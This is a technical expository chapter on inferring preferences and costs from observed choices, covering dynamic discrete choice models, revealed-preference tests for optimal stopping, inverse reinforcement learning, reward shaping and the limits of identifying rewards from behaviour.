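The second and third managers are equally patient, and no record of their earlier choices could distinguish them. An observer who assumed equal replacement costs when the third manager was in charge would predict more than twice as many high-mileage replacements in the last month as would occur. Some of the second manager's reluctance to replace a high-mileage engine appears in the third manager's costs as extra work, and the benefit of low mileage next month is correspondingly larger. The announcement removes that benefit but not the extra work.

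Other predictions do not depend on the reference payoff. If the price of engines fell by the same amount at every mileage, the second and third managers would again behave identically. A 20% fall would make the two behave differently, because 20% of 4.37 is more than 20% of 2.92. The same problem arises in models of firms that enter and leave a market. Researchers often assume that a closing firm gets nothing for its equipment, and this assumption can affect what the model predicts about a new policy.

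The discount factor can also change predictions. In Rust's calculations for the 1975 buses, the patient and impatient models predicted that Zurcher would replace the same number of engines at the actual price of parts, $4,343. But the impatient model predicted more replacements than the patient one if parts became cheaper, and fewer if they became more expensive. Prices varied too little during the study to show which model was right.

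### Data that can reveal patience

To identify the discount factor β, the observer needs a change that affects the future but not the present, such as the announcement. Before the announcement, the log odds of replacing a high-mileage engine are 0. For the patient manager with equal replacement costs, they fall to −1.45 in the last month. This fall equals β times the value of low mileage next month, which is 1.61, so β = 1.45/1.61 = 0.9. For the impatient manager, the log odds do not fall, so β is 0.

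Magnac and Thesmar point out that besides knowing the final date, the observer must assume that monthly costs are the same in the last month as before. The inferred β also still depends on the reference payoff. For the third manager, the log odds fall by 2.35, and an observer who assumed equal replacement costs would calculate a β of 1.46. That value is impossible, so in this case the observer could detect the mistake from the data.

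Abbring and Daljord study assumptions of this kind, which economists call exclusion restrictions. The observer assumes that an action has the same immediate payoff in two situations with different futures, and compares how often people choose it in each. Abbring and Daljord cite studies of households deciding whether to adopt green technology after a regulation changed their future expenses but not their current ones, and of people buying games consoles when they expected better or worse releases later. One such comparison gives an equation in which β is the only unknown. The equation can have several solutions, though many applied researchers had assumed it had just one. It does have only one solution in stopping problems and in renewal problems such as engine replacement.

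A single discount factor may also be too simple. Some people put an extra discount on everything that is not immediate, so they are more impatient about waiting from today until tomorrow than about waiting a day next month. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses exclusion restrictions in two different periods to separate this extra discount from ordinary impatience.

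When no suitable comparison exists, an assumption about the shape of the payoffs may narrow the range of possible discount factors. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, analysed farmers' crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. On one group of fields, farmers planted corn after corn about 40% of the time. For this group, assuming that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability put the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848. Most studies assume a discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99 instead of estimating it.

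## An observer who cannot see the evidence

In the dot and snack tasks, the observer had a model of the evidence. Someone studying a rival's radar, or diagnostic software whose code is unavailable, may know only the true state and what the system decided. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) gives this observer a test for optimal stopping and, for any decision maker that passes, a set of possible costs.

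### One decision maker in several environments

The decision maker in the model knows how likely each state of the world is at the start. It receives noisy signals one at a time, each at a cost, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and chooses an option when it stops. A wrong choice carries a penalty. The observer watches many of these decisions in two or more environments. The penalties differ between environments, but the signals, their reliability and the cost of waiting stay the same. The observer knows the starting probabilities and how often the decision maker chooses each option in each state, but not the signals, the penalties or, in the basic version, the decision times.

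An observer can learn almost nothing about costs from a single environment. A viewer who is right 80% of the time may be careful but have poor signals, or careless but have excellent ones. Whatever the penalty for errors, some combination of signals and waiting costs would make 80% the best place to stop. A second environment shows the observer another level of accuracy that the same viewer could have reached in the first. The viewer could have used the second strategy there but did not.

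### From many signals to one choice of information

The economists Caplin and Dean published the test in 2015 for people who decide once how much information to acquire. It also covers stopping problems, because a stopping rule determines how often the viewer ends up with each final belief. The earlier viewer's glances each point the right way with probability 0.7, and the viewer stops as soon as one side leads by two. This happens after 3.45 glances on average, always with a belief of 0.845 in the favoured answer. If each glance costs 0.05, the rule is equivalent to a single look that costs 0.172 and is right 84.5% of the time.

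The observer sees the viewer's choices but not the final beliefs behind them. Suppose a viewer answers "right" equally often at beliefs of 0.9 and 0.7. The observer sees only that 80% of those answers are correct, which is enough to calculate the viewer's average loss in the present environment. But in an environment where wrongly answering "right" costs 3 points and wrongly answering "left" costs 1, the viewer would switch to "left" at a belief of 0.7. The average loss would then be 0.5 points, but the observer would calculate 0.6 from the 80% figure. The observer may overestimate the loss from a borrowed strategy but never underestimates it, so this error never makes an optimal decision maker fail the test.

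### The two conditions

Let s_m(x, a) be the penalty in environment m for choosing option a when the true state is x, and let p_m(x | a) be the share of a choices made in state x. The first condition is that no choice can be improved, given what it reveals about belief:

Σₓ p_m(x | a)·s_m(x, a) ≤ Σₓ p_m(x | a)·s_m(x, b)  for all m, a and b

If 80% of "right" answers are correct, for example, "right" must have a lower expected penalty than "left" at a belief of 0.8.

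The second condition concerns the stopping strategies. Let G(l, m) be the average penalty in environment m for a decision maker who gathers evidence as in environment l and then picks the best option for m. If π(x) is the starting probability of state x and p_l(a | x) is the frequency of choice a in that state,

G(l, m) = Σₐ min_b Σₓ π(x)·p_l(a | x)·s_m(x, b)

For two environments, the condition is

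G(1, 1) + G(2, 2) ≤ G(2, 1) + G(1, 2)

With more environments, a circular exchange of strategies among any group of them must not lower the total. This condition does not include waiting costs because an exchange keeps the same strategies in use, so their total waiting cost does not change.

Suppose that left and right are equally common and a viewer is right 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second. The penalty for an error is 1 point in the first and 3 in the second. The average penalties total 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5. If the viewer swapped strategies between the environments, the total would rise to 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.7, so the viewer passes the test. If the penalties were instead 3 points in the first environment and 1 in the second, swapping would lower the total from 0.7 to 0.5. No waiting cost could then justify the behaviour, because the viewer would be taking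 more care where errors matter less.

The example also limits the waiting costs. Let C₁ and C₂ be the average total cost of time per decision in the two environments. In the first, the viewer passed up a reduction in penalties of 0.1 points, so the more accurate strategy must cost at least 0.1 more. In the second, the viewer accepted the extra cost to save 0.3 points. Therefore

0.1 ≤ C₂ − C₁ ≤ 0.3

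Every difference in this range explains the choices equally well, and more trials would not narrow the range. Adding the same amount to both costs also leaves the choices unchanged, so the observer learns about the difference between the costs but not their level. If the penalties are unknown too, the choices show only that the penalty for an error is at least as large in the second environment as in the first.

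### Adding decision times

The sets become smaller when the observer knows how long decisions take. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy apply the test to sequential hypothesis testing, the problem that Wald studied, in which every signal costs the same. The observer can set that cost to 1, so that the waiting cost equals the mean decision time. They also assume that the bounds are fixed and that the penalties are similar enough that using another environment's strategy would not change which option is best at the end. In each environment, the average penalty plus the mean decision time must then be no higher than it would be with the strategy from any other environment.

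The table applies this to the earlier viewer with a drift of 1, assuming both kinds of error have the same penalty. The penalties are in units of the cost of watching for one second. The last column shows the penalties that an observer who knew the evidence process would calculate for a single decision.

| Accuracy | Mean decision time (s) | Penalty, from the 80% and 90% environments | Penalty, from all three | Penalty, evidence process known |
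|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.416 | at most 4.63 | at most 3.82 | 3.26 |
| 85% | 0.607 | – | 3.82 to 5.44 | 4.48 |
| 90% | 0.879 | at least 4.63 | at least 5.44 | 6.64 |

Dividing the extra 0.463 seconds by the 0.1 reduction in errors gives 4.63. A viewer's penalty must be above 4.63 if they accept that exchange and below it if they decline. The third environment narrows both ranges, but only the middle environment has limits on both sides.

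In a simulation with three environments and 100,000 trials in each, the true penalties lay inside the calculated set. The theorem guarantees this for an optimal decision maker, apart from sampling error, so the simulation checks the calculation and not the theory. Another simulation used 100 environments, four possible states and penalties drawn at random between 4 and 10. The researchers calculated a single estimate by searching for penalties that satisfied the inequalities by a wide margin, with a term that discouraged large values. The smallest error was 4.2% of the overall size of the penalties. Guessing 7 for every penalty would give an error of about 24%, so the method recovered substantial information about them. But the researchers reached 4.2% by trying different strengths for the term and comparing each estimate with the true penalties, which a real observer would not know.

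### What a decision maker has to do to pass

A decision maker passes if each of its strategies is at least as good as the others it was seen to use, even if a better one exists. Suppose the viewer in the 80% environment has a penalty of 4.5. The average penalty plus the cost of time is then 1.316 there and would be 1.329 with the 90% strategy, so the viewer passes the two-environment test. Stopping at 85% accuracy would have lowered the total to 1.282, but an observer who never saw that strategy and does not know the signals cannot tell that it was available.

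The basic test is weaker still when both the penalties and the waiting costs are unknown. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, points out that any behaviour satisfies both conditions if the decision maker gets the same payoff whatever happens and information is free. He therefore requires the inequalities to hold by some positive margin, which excludes this trivial explanation but does not always give the test much power. With two directions and equal penalties for both errors within each environment, any two different accuracies above 50% still pass, because the observer can assign the larger penalty to the more accurate environment and multiply all the costs until they meet the margin. To make failure a real possibility, the observer needs to know something about the penalties, such as which environment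 has the larger one.

The monograph also makes the test easier to compute. With ten environments, checking exchanges within every group of two or more means considering 1,013 groups. Krishnamurthy instead treats the waiting costs as unknowns and compares each environment with each of the others, which takes 90 comparisons. The two versions are equivalent. If no exchange lowers the total penalty, waiting costs can be assigned to the strategies so that the strategy used in each environment has the lowest sum of penalty and waiting cost there.

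Krishnamurthy also estimates the cost of an unobserved strategy, using the lowest cost at which the observed strategies would still be optimal. Caplin and Dean's construction gives every such strategy an infinite cost, which fits the data but is hard to believe. In the example with penalties of 1 and 3, suppose the observer settles on waiting costs of 0.2 and 0.4. A strategy with 85% accuracy must then cost at least 0.25, or the viewer would have preferred it.

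### Searching for a hidden object

In the second application, the decision maker looks for an object hidden in one of several places. They may miss the object even when they search the right place, and they stop when they find it. The cost of searching each place differs across environments. For each true location, the observer knows how many times the decision maker searched each place on average, but not the order of the searches or the chance of a miss.

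Suppose that there are two equally likely places, A and B, and that searching the right one succeeds two times in three. In one environment the searcher starts with A and then alternates, which leads to an average of 1.5 searches of A and 1 of B. In another, the searcher starts with B, and the averages are reversed. If searching A costs 1 in both environments and searching B costs b, the first pattern is the cheaper one only if

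1.5 + b ≤ 1 + 1.5b

so b is at least 1 in the first environment. By the same argument, it is at most 1 in the second. An observer who knew the chance of a miss could go further. After one failed search of A, the object is three times as likely to be in B, so a searcher who then moves to B must have a cost there of no more than 3. Without that knowledge, b has no upper limit in the first environment.

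### Limited data

The theorems assume unlimited trials. With a finite number, the observer can only estimate choice frequencies, so an optimal decision maker may fail the test by chance. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy set upper limits on the probabilities of rejecting an optimal decision maker and of accepting a non-optimal one. The limits depend on how far the observed frequencies would have to move to reverse the result. They fall exponentially with the number of trials for the general test, and in inverse proportion to it for search. The version with decision times also requires the observer to know the longest time a decision could take. In the simulation with 100 environments, the limits applied once each environment had more than about 1,000 trials.

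With penalties of 1 and 3, the viewer who is right 80% and 90% of the time would fail only if the two observed accuracies were in the wrong order, which requires at least one to be off by at least 5 percentage points. The inequality behind the proof limits the chance that a frequency estimated from K trials is off by more than ε to 2·exp(−2Kε²). For each environment, that chance is at most 16% with 500 trials and less than 0.01% with 2,000. This limit is cautious, because an accuracy of 80% estimated from 500 trials would be that far off only about 0.5% of the time.

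### What the observer gives up, and what becomes unnecessary

Unlike the method of Drugowitsch and colleagues, the test cannot recover c(t), because each strategy has only a total cost. The test cannot distinguish a steadily rising cost from a constant one if both produce the same totals.

In return, the observer does not need to know whether bounds fall, whether the drift varies between trials or how long sensing and moving take. The general revealed-preference test even allows attention to change, as it may have done in the earlier experiment where larger rewards increased the drift. Closer attention counts as part of a more demanding strategy, provided that it would have been equally demanding in the other environments. The version that uses decision times cannot allow for such changes, because time does not measure the extra effort.

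The assumption that waiting costs the same everywhere is harder to defend when trials follow one another in a session of fixed length. The cost of time then includes lost future reward, which depends on the payoffs. Suppose a viewer with a drift of 1 finds watching effortless and waits 2 seconds between trials. In one environment, a correct answer earns 1 point and an error earns nothing. In another, a correct answer earns 0.45 points and an error loses 0.45. A viewer who maximises reward per second is right 79% of the time in the first environment and 91% in the second. An observer using the test would conclude that an error matters more in the second, although the difference between success and failure is only 0.9 points there, compared with 1 in the first. The viewer takes longer in the second environment because the next trial is worth less. This problem does not arise if the session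 has a fixed number of trials.

### Medical diagnosis with known tests

*Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) studies an observer with the opposite information. A doctor chooses which test to order, when to stop testing and what to diagnose, and a complication may end the process first. The observer knows how reliable each test is, how likely each test and disease are to lead to a complication, and how common the diseases are. The observer also sees every test the doctor ordered and its result, but does not need to know which disease the patient really had.

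This information is enough to calculate what a well-informed doctor should believe at each step. Even the absence of a complication counts as evidence. If two diseases are equally likely and the risk of a complication during a test is 20% for one and 2% for the other, the probability of the first disease falls from 0.5 to 0.45 when the patient has no complication, before anyone looks at the test result. The doctor's priorities can then be inferred from the choices made at each belief. A doctor who stops testing and diagnoses a lethal disease at a probability of 0.3, when the only alternative is a mild one, must consider missing the lethal disease at least 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as missing the mild one.

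Doctors are not perfectly consistent, so the model makes better options more likely but not certain, using the same form of choice probability as Rust's. The method estimates how much weight the doctor gives to diagnosing each disease correctly, avoiding a complication with each disease and saving the cost of each test. It also estimates how consistent the doctor is. As Rust did, the researchers calculate how probable the observed decisions would be under one set of weights. The computer then moves repeatedly to neighbouring sets, favouring those that explain the decisions better. The sets it visits approximate a posterior distribution over the doctor's priorities.

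Jarrett and van der Schaar tested the method only on simulated doctors. From 300 cases, it recovered weights close to the true values of 0.25 and 0.75 for the two possible errors in a check before surgery. It also detected that one simulated hospital favoured a particular test when the rest of the network did not. In a third simulation, the method treated the doctor as optimal even though the doctor looked only one step ahead. The inferred weights still ranked the two diseases in the order implied by the doctor's thresholds. The researchers think such weights describe what a doctor in effect prioritises, and accept that the weights would be meaningless for someone who chose at random.

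The method needs data from only one environment, but the data must vary enough to estimate the weights. In the simulations, patients began with widely different probabilities of disease, and the researchers warn that identical starting probabilities might not provide enough variation. They also assume that, for a given disease, test results are independent of one another. If a patient's unusual blood chemistry makes the same test give the same wrong result twice, the observer will overestimate how sure the doctor should have been and misjudge the doctor's priorities.

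A posterior distribution ranks the possible explanations, whereas Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's set leaves them unranked. Part of that ranking comes from the observer's prior assumptions. For example, doubling every weight and halving the doctor's consistency leaves all the predicted decisions unchanged, so data from any number of patients cannot help the observer choose between the two descriptions.

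## Sequential decisions in general: many rewards explain one behaviour

Doubling all of a doctor's priorities changes nothing important, but other changes to a reward can reverse what it seems to reveal about someone without changing the behaviour. Machine-learning researchers study these changes in a general model called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor β. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. In Rust's study, the states were mileages and the actions were keeping and replacing the engine. In the dots task, a state is a belief and the elapsed time.

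### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Suppose that the reward depends only on the state. Ng and Russell found the condition that such a reward must meet to make a given policy optimal. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, and let Pₐ be the same table for an alternative action a. The condition, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives it, is

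(P − Pₐ)(I − βP)⁻¹R ≥ 0  for every action a

where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − βP)⁻¹R is the value of each state to someone who follows the policy, and multiplying it by P or Pₐ gives the average value of the next state. The condition therefore requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to a next state at least as good as any other action would. The reward in the present state drops out because the decision maker collects it whatever the action.

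Take a courier who can be at the depot, in the street or at a customer's house. Each turn, the courier either waits or walks on to the next place, and the house leads back to the depot. Suppose that β is 0.9 and that the courier walks from the depot to the house and then stays there. Ng and Russell's condition reduces to two inequalities:

R(house) ≥ R(street)  and  0.1·R(street) + 0.9·R(house) ≥ R(depot)

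A courier who enjoys the house (reward 1 there, 0 elsewhere) satisfies both. So does one who merely dislikes the depot (−1 there, 0 elsewhere), or one who gets 1 at the house, 0.8 at the depot and 0 in the street.

A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies both inequalities. It makes the left-hand side of the general condition zero for any policy, so every policy is optimal. Martin, in *Lecture6 IRL*, describes one way to avoid such answers: choose the reward that makes the best action better than the second-best by as much as possible. This gives the observer a definite answer, but the courier's behaviour is no evidence that the gap is large.

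### Different rewards for the same round

Now suppose the courier keeps walking round the three places in a circle. If rewards depended only on the place, each place would have to be at least as valuable as the one before it. This is possible only if all three are equally valuable, and then walking is no better than waiting. To explain why the courier walks, the observer has to let the reward depend on the step taken.

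The table gives four such rewards. In the first, the courier receives 10 on reaching the customer.

| Step | Payment on delivery | Payment in advance | Payment on return | Dislike of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to street | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Street to house | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| House to depot | 0 | 0 | 11.11 | 0 |
| Waiting at the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.32 |
| Waiting in the street | 0 | −1 | 0 | −3.69 |
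| Waiting at the house | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | −2.99 |

With a β of 0.9, it is best to keep walking under all four rewards. The courier's loss from waiting for one turn is also the same under each reward. In the street, for example, it is 3.69 in every column. But the rewards differ in whether waiting in the street is unpleasant in itself. Under the first reward, the courier loses only because waiting delays the payment, whereas under the fourth, the courier gets nothing from deliveries and hates standing still.

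Ng, Harada and Russell described the relation between such rewards in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and change the reward for going from state s to state s′ by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + β·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is called potential shaping. Setting Φ to 10 in the street and 0 elsewhere turns the first column into the second. The reward for entering the street rises by 0.9 × 10 = 9. The reward for leaving it falls by 10, which cancels the payment on delivery, and the reward for waiting there changes by 9 − 10 = −1.

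Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged because it subtracts at the next step whatever it added on entering a state. Along any route, the changes sum to −Φ of the starting state, which no choice affects. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the undiscounted case, where shaping adds nothing in total to any route that returns to its starting point. The fourth column uses each state's value as its potential. The online notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this makes the value of every state zero, so each number in the column is the long-run loss from waiting.

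Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, conversely, shaping is the only change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, that preserves the best policy in every environment. In a particular environment, other changes may also preserve it. For example, the courier who went to the house and stayed there would do the same if the reward at the depot fell from 0 to −1.

### People who choose with graded probabilities

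Someone who always takes the best action reveals which action is best but not by how much. As with the bus engines, graded choices, in which better actions are only more likely, reveal more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much an observer can learn from such choices. In their model, the decision maker receives a bonus for being unpredictable, with weight λ, which leads to choice probabilities of the same form as Rust's. If π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, the rewards that fit are

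f(s, a) = λ·ln π(a | s) + v(s) − β·Σ T(s′ | s, a)·v(s′)

where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The observer can choose any function v, and each choice gives exactly one reward. That reward produces the observed probabilities, and v turns out to be the value of each state under it.

With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so only n(k − 1) of them are independent, which leaves one free number per state. In the bus example with two mileage states, two assumptions about the payoffs fixed the two free numbers.

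Cao and colleagues add that many popular methods resolve this ambiguity implicitly. These methods assume that the probability of an action depends only on its immediate reward, which amounts to making v the same in every state. An observer who uses them therefore treats the person as short-sighted.

The free function exists because the attraction of an action combines its immediate reward with the value of what comes next. An observer who can change the weight of the future can separate the two. Suppose β falls from 0.9 to 0.5 for the couriers in the first two columns. Waiting one turn in the street now loses 5.71 for the courier paid on delivery, but only 2.29 for the one paid in advance. If their chance of waiting depends on the loss, the first courier will wait in the street less often than the second. If the couriers never made mistakes, both would keep walking, and the observer would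 learn nothing from the change.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, identifies it up to a constant. The earlier announcement that a bus would be scrapped at the end of the month in effect sets the discount factor to zero, which provides the second observation. For the manager whose worn engines cost more to replace, the log odds of replacing in the last month are −3.37 at low mileage and −2.35 at high mileage. These are the differences in immediate reward between replacing and keeping the engine. Before the announcement, the log odds were −2.20 and 0, so the future benefit of a new engine must account for the gaps of 1.17 and 2.35.

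If β is known to be 0.9, the observer can calculate from each gap how much more a low-mileage engine is worth than a high-mileage one. At low mileage, replacing raises the chance of low mileage next month by one half, so the difference in value is 1.17 / (0.9 × 0.5), or about 2.61. At high mileage it is 2.35 / 0.9, again about 2.61. The observer can then use this difference and the choice frequencies to calculate the running cost at high mileage, 2.02, and the replacement costs, 3.37 and 4.37, without assuming that replacement costs the same in both states. Only a constant added to all four payoffs remains unknown. Comparing the two estimates of the difference is also a test, because no single reward would fit both periods if they disagreed.

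The two situations have to differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this requirement in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one shaping in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same false one. For example, if actions don't affect the next state, people choose the same way at every discount factor, so observing them at a second discount factor adds no information. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments and treats separately the case where only the discount factor changes. Cao and colleagues warn that the result may also be unstable. If the two situations are nearly alike, the observer has to divide a small difference in behaviour by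 a small difference in circumstances, and sampling error can dominate the answer.

A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment, because behaviour changes as the time left to collect rewards runs out. One environment may be enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the observer knows the final payoff, can assume that rewards do not change with time, and sees a problem where the available actions lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states. If rewards may change with time, the observer still cannot determine the free function.

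### Which ambiguities matter

Any column of the table can be used to predict the courier's route, but the columns give different answers about whether the courier minds waiting. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general rule that ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. They then calculate what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce it. The table omits events that can never happen.

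| What the observer has | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Graded choices | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of one action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of histories | Nothing |

The last two rows concern people who compare two sequences of events and say which is better. Here too, the frequency of mistakes shows how strong each preference is, whereas a person who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of their preferences. This depends on the assumed form of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of noise would not reveal strength.

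Nearly all the ambiguities they studied are harmless when the goal is to find the best policy in the same environment. The exception is the ambiguity left by noiseless comparisons, which reveal only an order of preference and so do not show which risks are worth taking.

An ambiguity in the reward that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. Suppose the customer is at home half the time, and the courier receives 10 if the customer is in and 0 otherwise, an average of 5. A reward of −10 if the customer is in and 20 if the customer is out has the same average and leads to the same behaviour. If the customer is now in 90% of the time, the first reward averages 9 and the second −7. Skalse and colleagues prove that where the probabilities change, rewards that fit the old behaviour can have any average in the new environment. This problem disappears if the observer can assume that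 the reward depends only on the state and action, and not on what happens next, but the observer must still rule out shaping in some other way.

### Why the dots task gave a single cost

In the dots task, the experimenter ruled out shaping by setting the payoff for answering. Shaping changes the reward for a step by the potential at its end minus the potential at its start. Answering ends the trial, where Skalse and colleagues define the potential as zero, so shaping lowers the payoff for answering at belief g and time t by the potential Φ(g, t). The observer already knows that payoff at every belief and time, so Φ must be zero throughout. In a series of trials, each answer leads to the start of the next trial instead of an end. Keeping the payoffs fixed then forces the potential to be the same everywhere, and a constant potential doesn't change the cost.

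The argument depends on knowing how much the viewer values an answer, as well as what the experimenter pays for it. Suppose one viewer's internal cost of watching is 0.139 points per second. Adding a potential that rises by 0.1 points per second gives a second viewer, whose cost is only 0.039 points per second but who values any answer 0.1 points less for each second it takes, perhaps because slow answers are embarrassing. The two viewers behave identically. A potential that depended on belief would give another viewer with the same behaviour, who enjoyed becoming surer but got less satisfaction from the answer itself.

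To infer the cost of time from viewers who stop exactly at a bound, the observer must exclude shaping and also assume that the cost depends on time alone. If viewers instead had graded probabilities of waiting and answering, and the observer could see their beliefs, the choice frequencies would give an equation at every belief. The formula of Cao and colleagues would then give the cost of waiting at each belief separately.

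### When nobody knows how the person plans

All of these results assume that the observer knows how a reward leads to behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and error. Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation knows only the policy that the reward and planner produce together.

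Any reward can explain any behaviour if the planner is suitable. Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme pairs that always fit:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action actually taken and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person has the negative of that reward, and the planner picks the action with the lowest.

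More data cannot rule out these pairs, because each is built from the complete record of behaviour. Changing the discount factor or the environment, which helped Cao and colleagues, does not help here.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so adding a few lines to a description of any pair gives a description of the behaviour. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour. But each extreme pair can be described by adding a few lines to a description of the behaviour, so all three are about as simple as a pair can be.

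Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward from its negative. If a planner and a reward together fit the behaviour, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it again before planning. The new pair predicts the same behaviour, and its description is hardly longer.

For the remaining step, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with supporting arguments, that a sensible description is more complicated than the extreme ones. A sensible description has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. These points make the conjecture plausible but do not prove it. The measure of simplicity also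 depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the right pair the shortest. Using a different measure that counts running time as well as length does not solve the problem.

If a program acts on behalf of someone whose reward could be anything, then whatever it does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some possible reward.

### One slow chooser

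Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an error earns nothing and each second of watching subtracts 0.307 points. The earlier viewer with a drift of 1 should stop when the running total reaches 0.693 in either direction. This viewer will then take 0.416 seconds on average and be right 80% of the time. A slower viewer stops at 0.75 instead, takes 0.476 seconds on average and is right 82% of the time. The table gives four explanations that fit this behaviour exactly.

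| Explanation | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Values accuracy | Stops at the best moment | Points, with a private penalty of 0.11 for an error |
| Misjudges difficulty | Stops at the best moment for a drift of 1.23 | Points |
| Picked a bound at random | Stops at 0.75 whatever the reward | Anything |
| Works against their own interests | Does what would be best for the opposite reward | Points and penalties from the first row, with all signs reversed |

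The first chooser would gain nothing by hurrying, the second would earn more, and the third might want anything. A person who stopped at random moments, regardless of the evidence, would be easier to detect, because with a drift of 1 and a mean decision time of 0.476 seconds they could be right at most about 75% of the time.

Telling the chooser the true strength of the evidence might separate the first two explanations. Someone who had misjudged it should lower the bound to 0.693, whereas someone who values accuracy should keep it at 0.75. But a chooser who keeps the bound at 0.75 may not believe the experimenter, so the observer has to assume something about how people respond to instructions before drawing a conclusion.

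### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that preferences can be known. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will determine the rest.

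Modest assumptions narrow down the explanations for the slow chooser's behaviour. If the observer assumes that people prefer more points to fewer, the last explanation in the table fails. If the chooser also raises the bound when errors are penalised more heavily, the third explanation becomes hard to believe, although a planner that mimics this response for no reason would still fit. Neither assumption distinguishes a love of accuracy from a misjudgement of difficulty.

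To separate those, the observer needs a model of the likely mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and discounting the near future too steeply, and inferred each person's biases and preferences together. This works if the model includes the person's real biases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe another approach, in which a computer learns the planner by starting with a nearly rational one and adapting it to the behaviour of someone who makes systematic errors. Alternatively, the computer can learn how a person plans from tasks where the reward is known. An experimenter could use such tasks to measure how much the slow chooser overrates evidence and then correct for it elsewhere, but only if the bias is the same in both settings.

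Another proposal treats apparent mistakes as the best use of limited time and computing power. On this view, the slow chooser's bound might be a good one for the mix of problems people usually face. Armstrong and Mindermann think the proposal would be extremely difficult to apply. They also reject its assumption that people want roughly what evolution selected for.

Evidence from inside the decision maker can help identify the reward when behaviour alone cannot. In one of their examples, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker and calls. Bob could beat her only with two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may want his money and have estimated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have estimated from his confidence that he will probably win. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to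 call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could see which estimate she used and how she used it. For a human Alice, the observer would first have to work out what the activity in her brain represents.

Brain recordings and reports of confidence could serve this purpose in studies of decisions. If the slow chooser reports being 86% sure on stopping but is right only 82% of the time, it becomes more likely that they misjudged the difficulty, because someone who believed the drift was 1.23 would be about 86% sure. Response times also add information, as they did for choices between goods. Each kind of evidence requires its own assumption about how it relates to what the person believes or wants.

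### A slightly wrong model of the person

In practice, observers assume a simple planner that they know is not quite right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors of this kind are tolerable. Suppose an observer assumes one planner while the person uses another, and finds a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly under the wrong assumption. The error is tolerable if any reward found this way is equivalent to the true one. The weaker of their two standards of equivalence requires the two rewards to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

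A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error by either standard. The model in which people choose better actions more often, with probabilities of the form Rust used, correctly recovers the best policies as long as people take every action sometimes and the best action most often in each state. The slow chooser who overrates the evidence does not meet this condition, because the chooser always waits when the total is between 0.693 and 0.75, even though answering would earn more. By the stronger standard, this second model tolerates only a mistake about how consistent people are.

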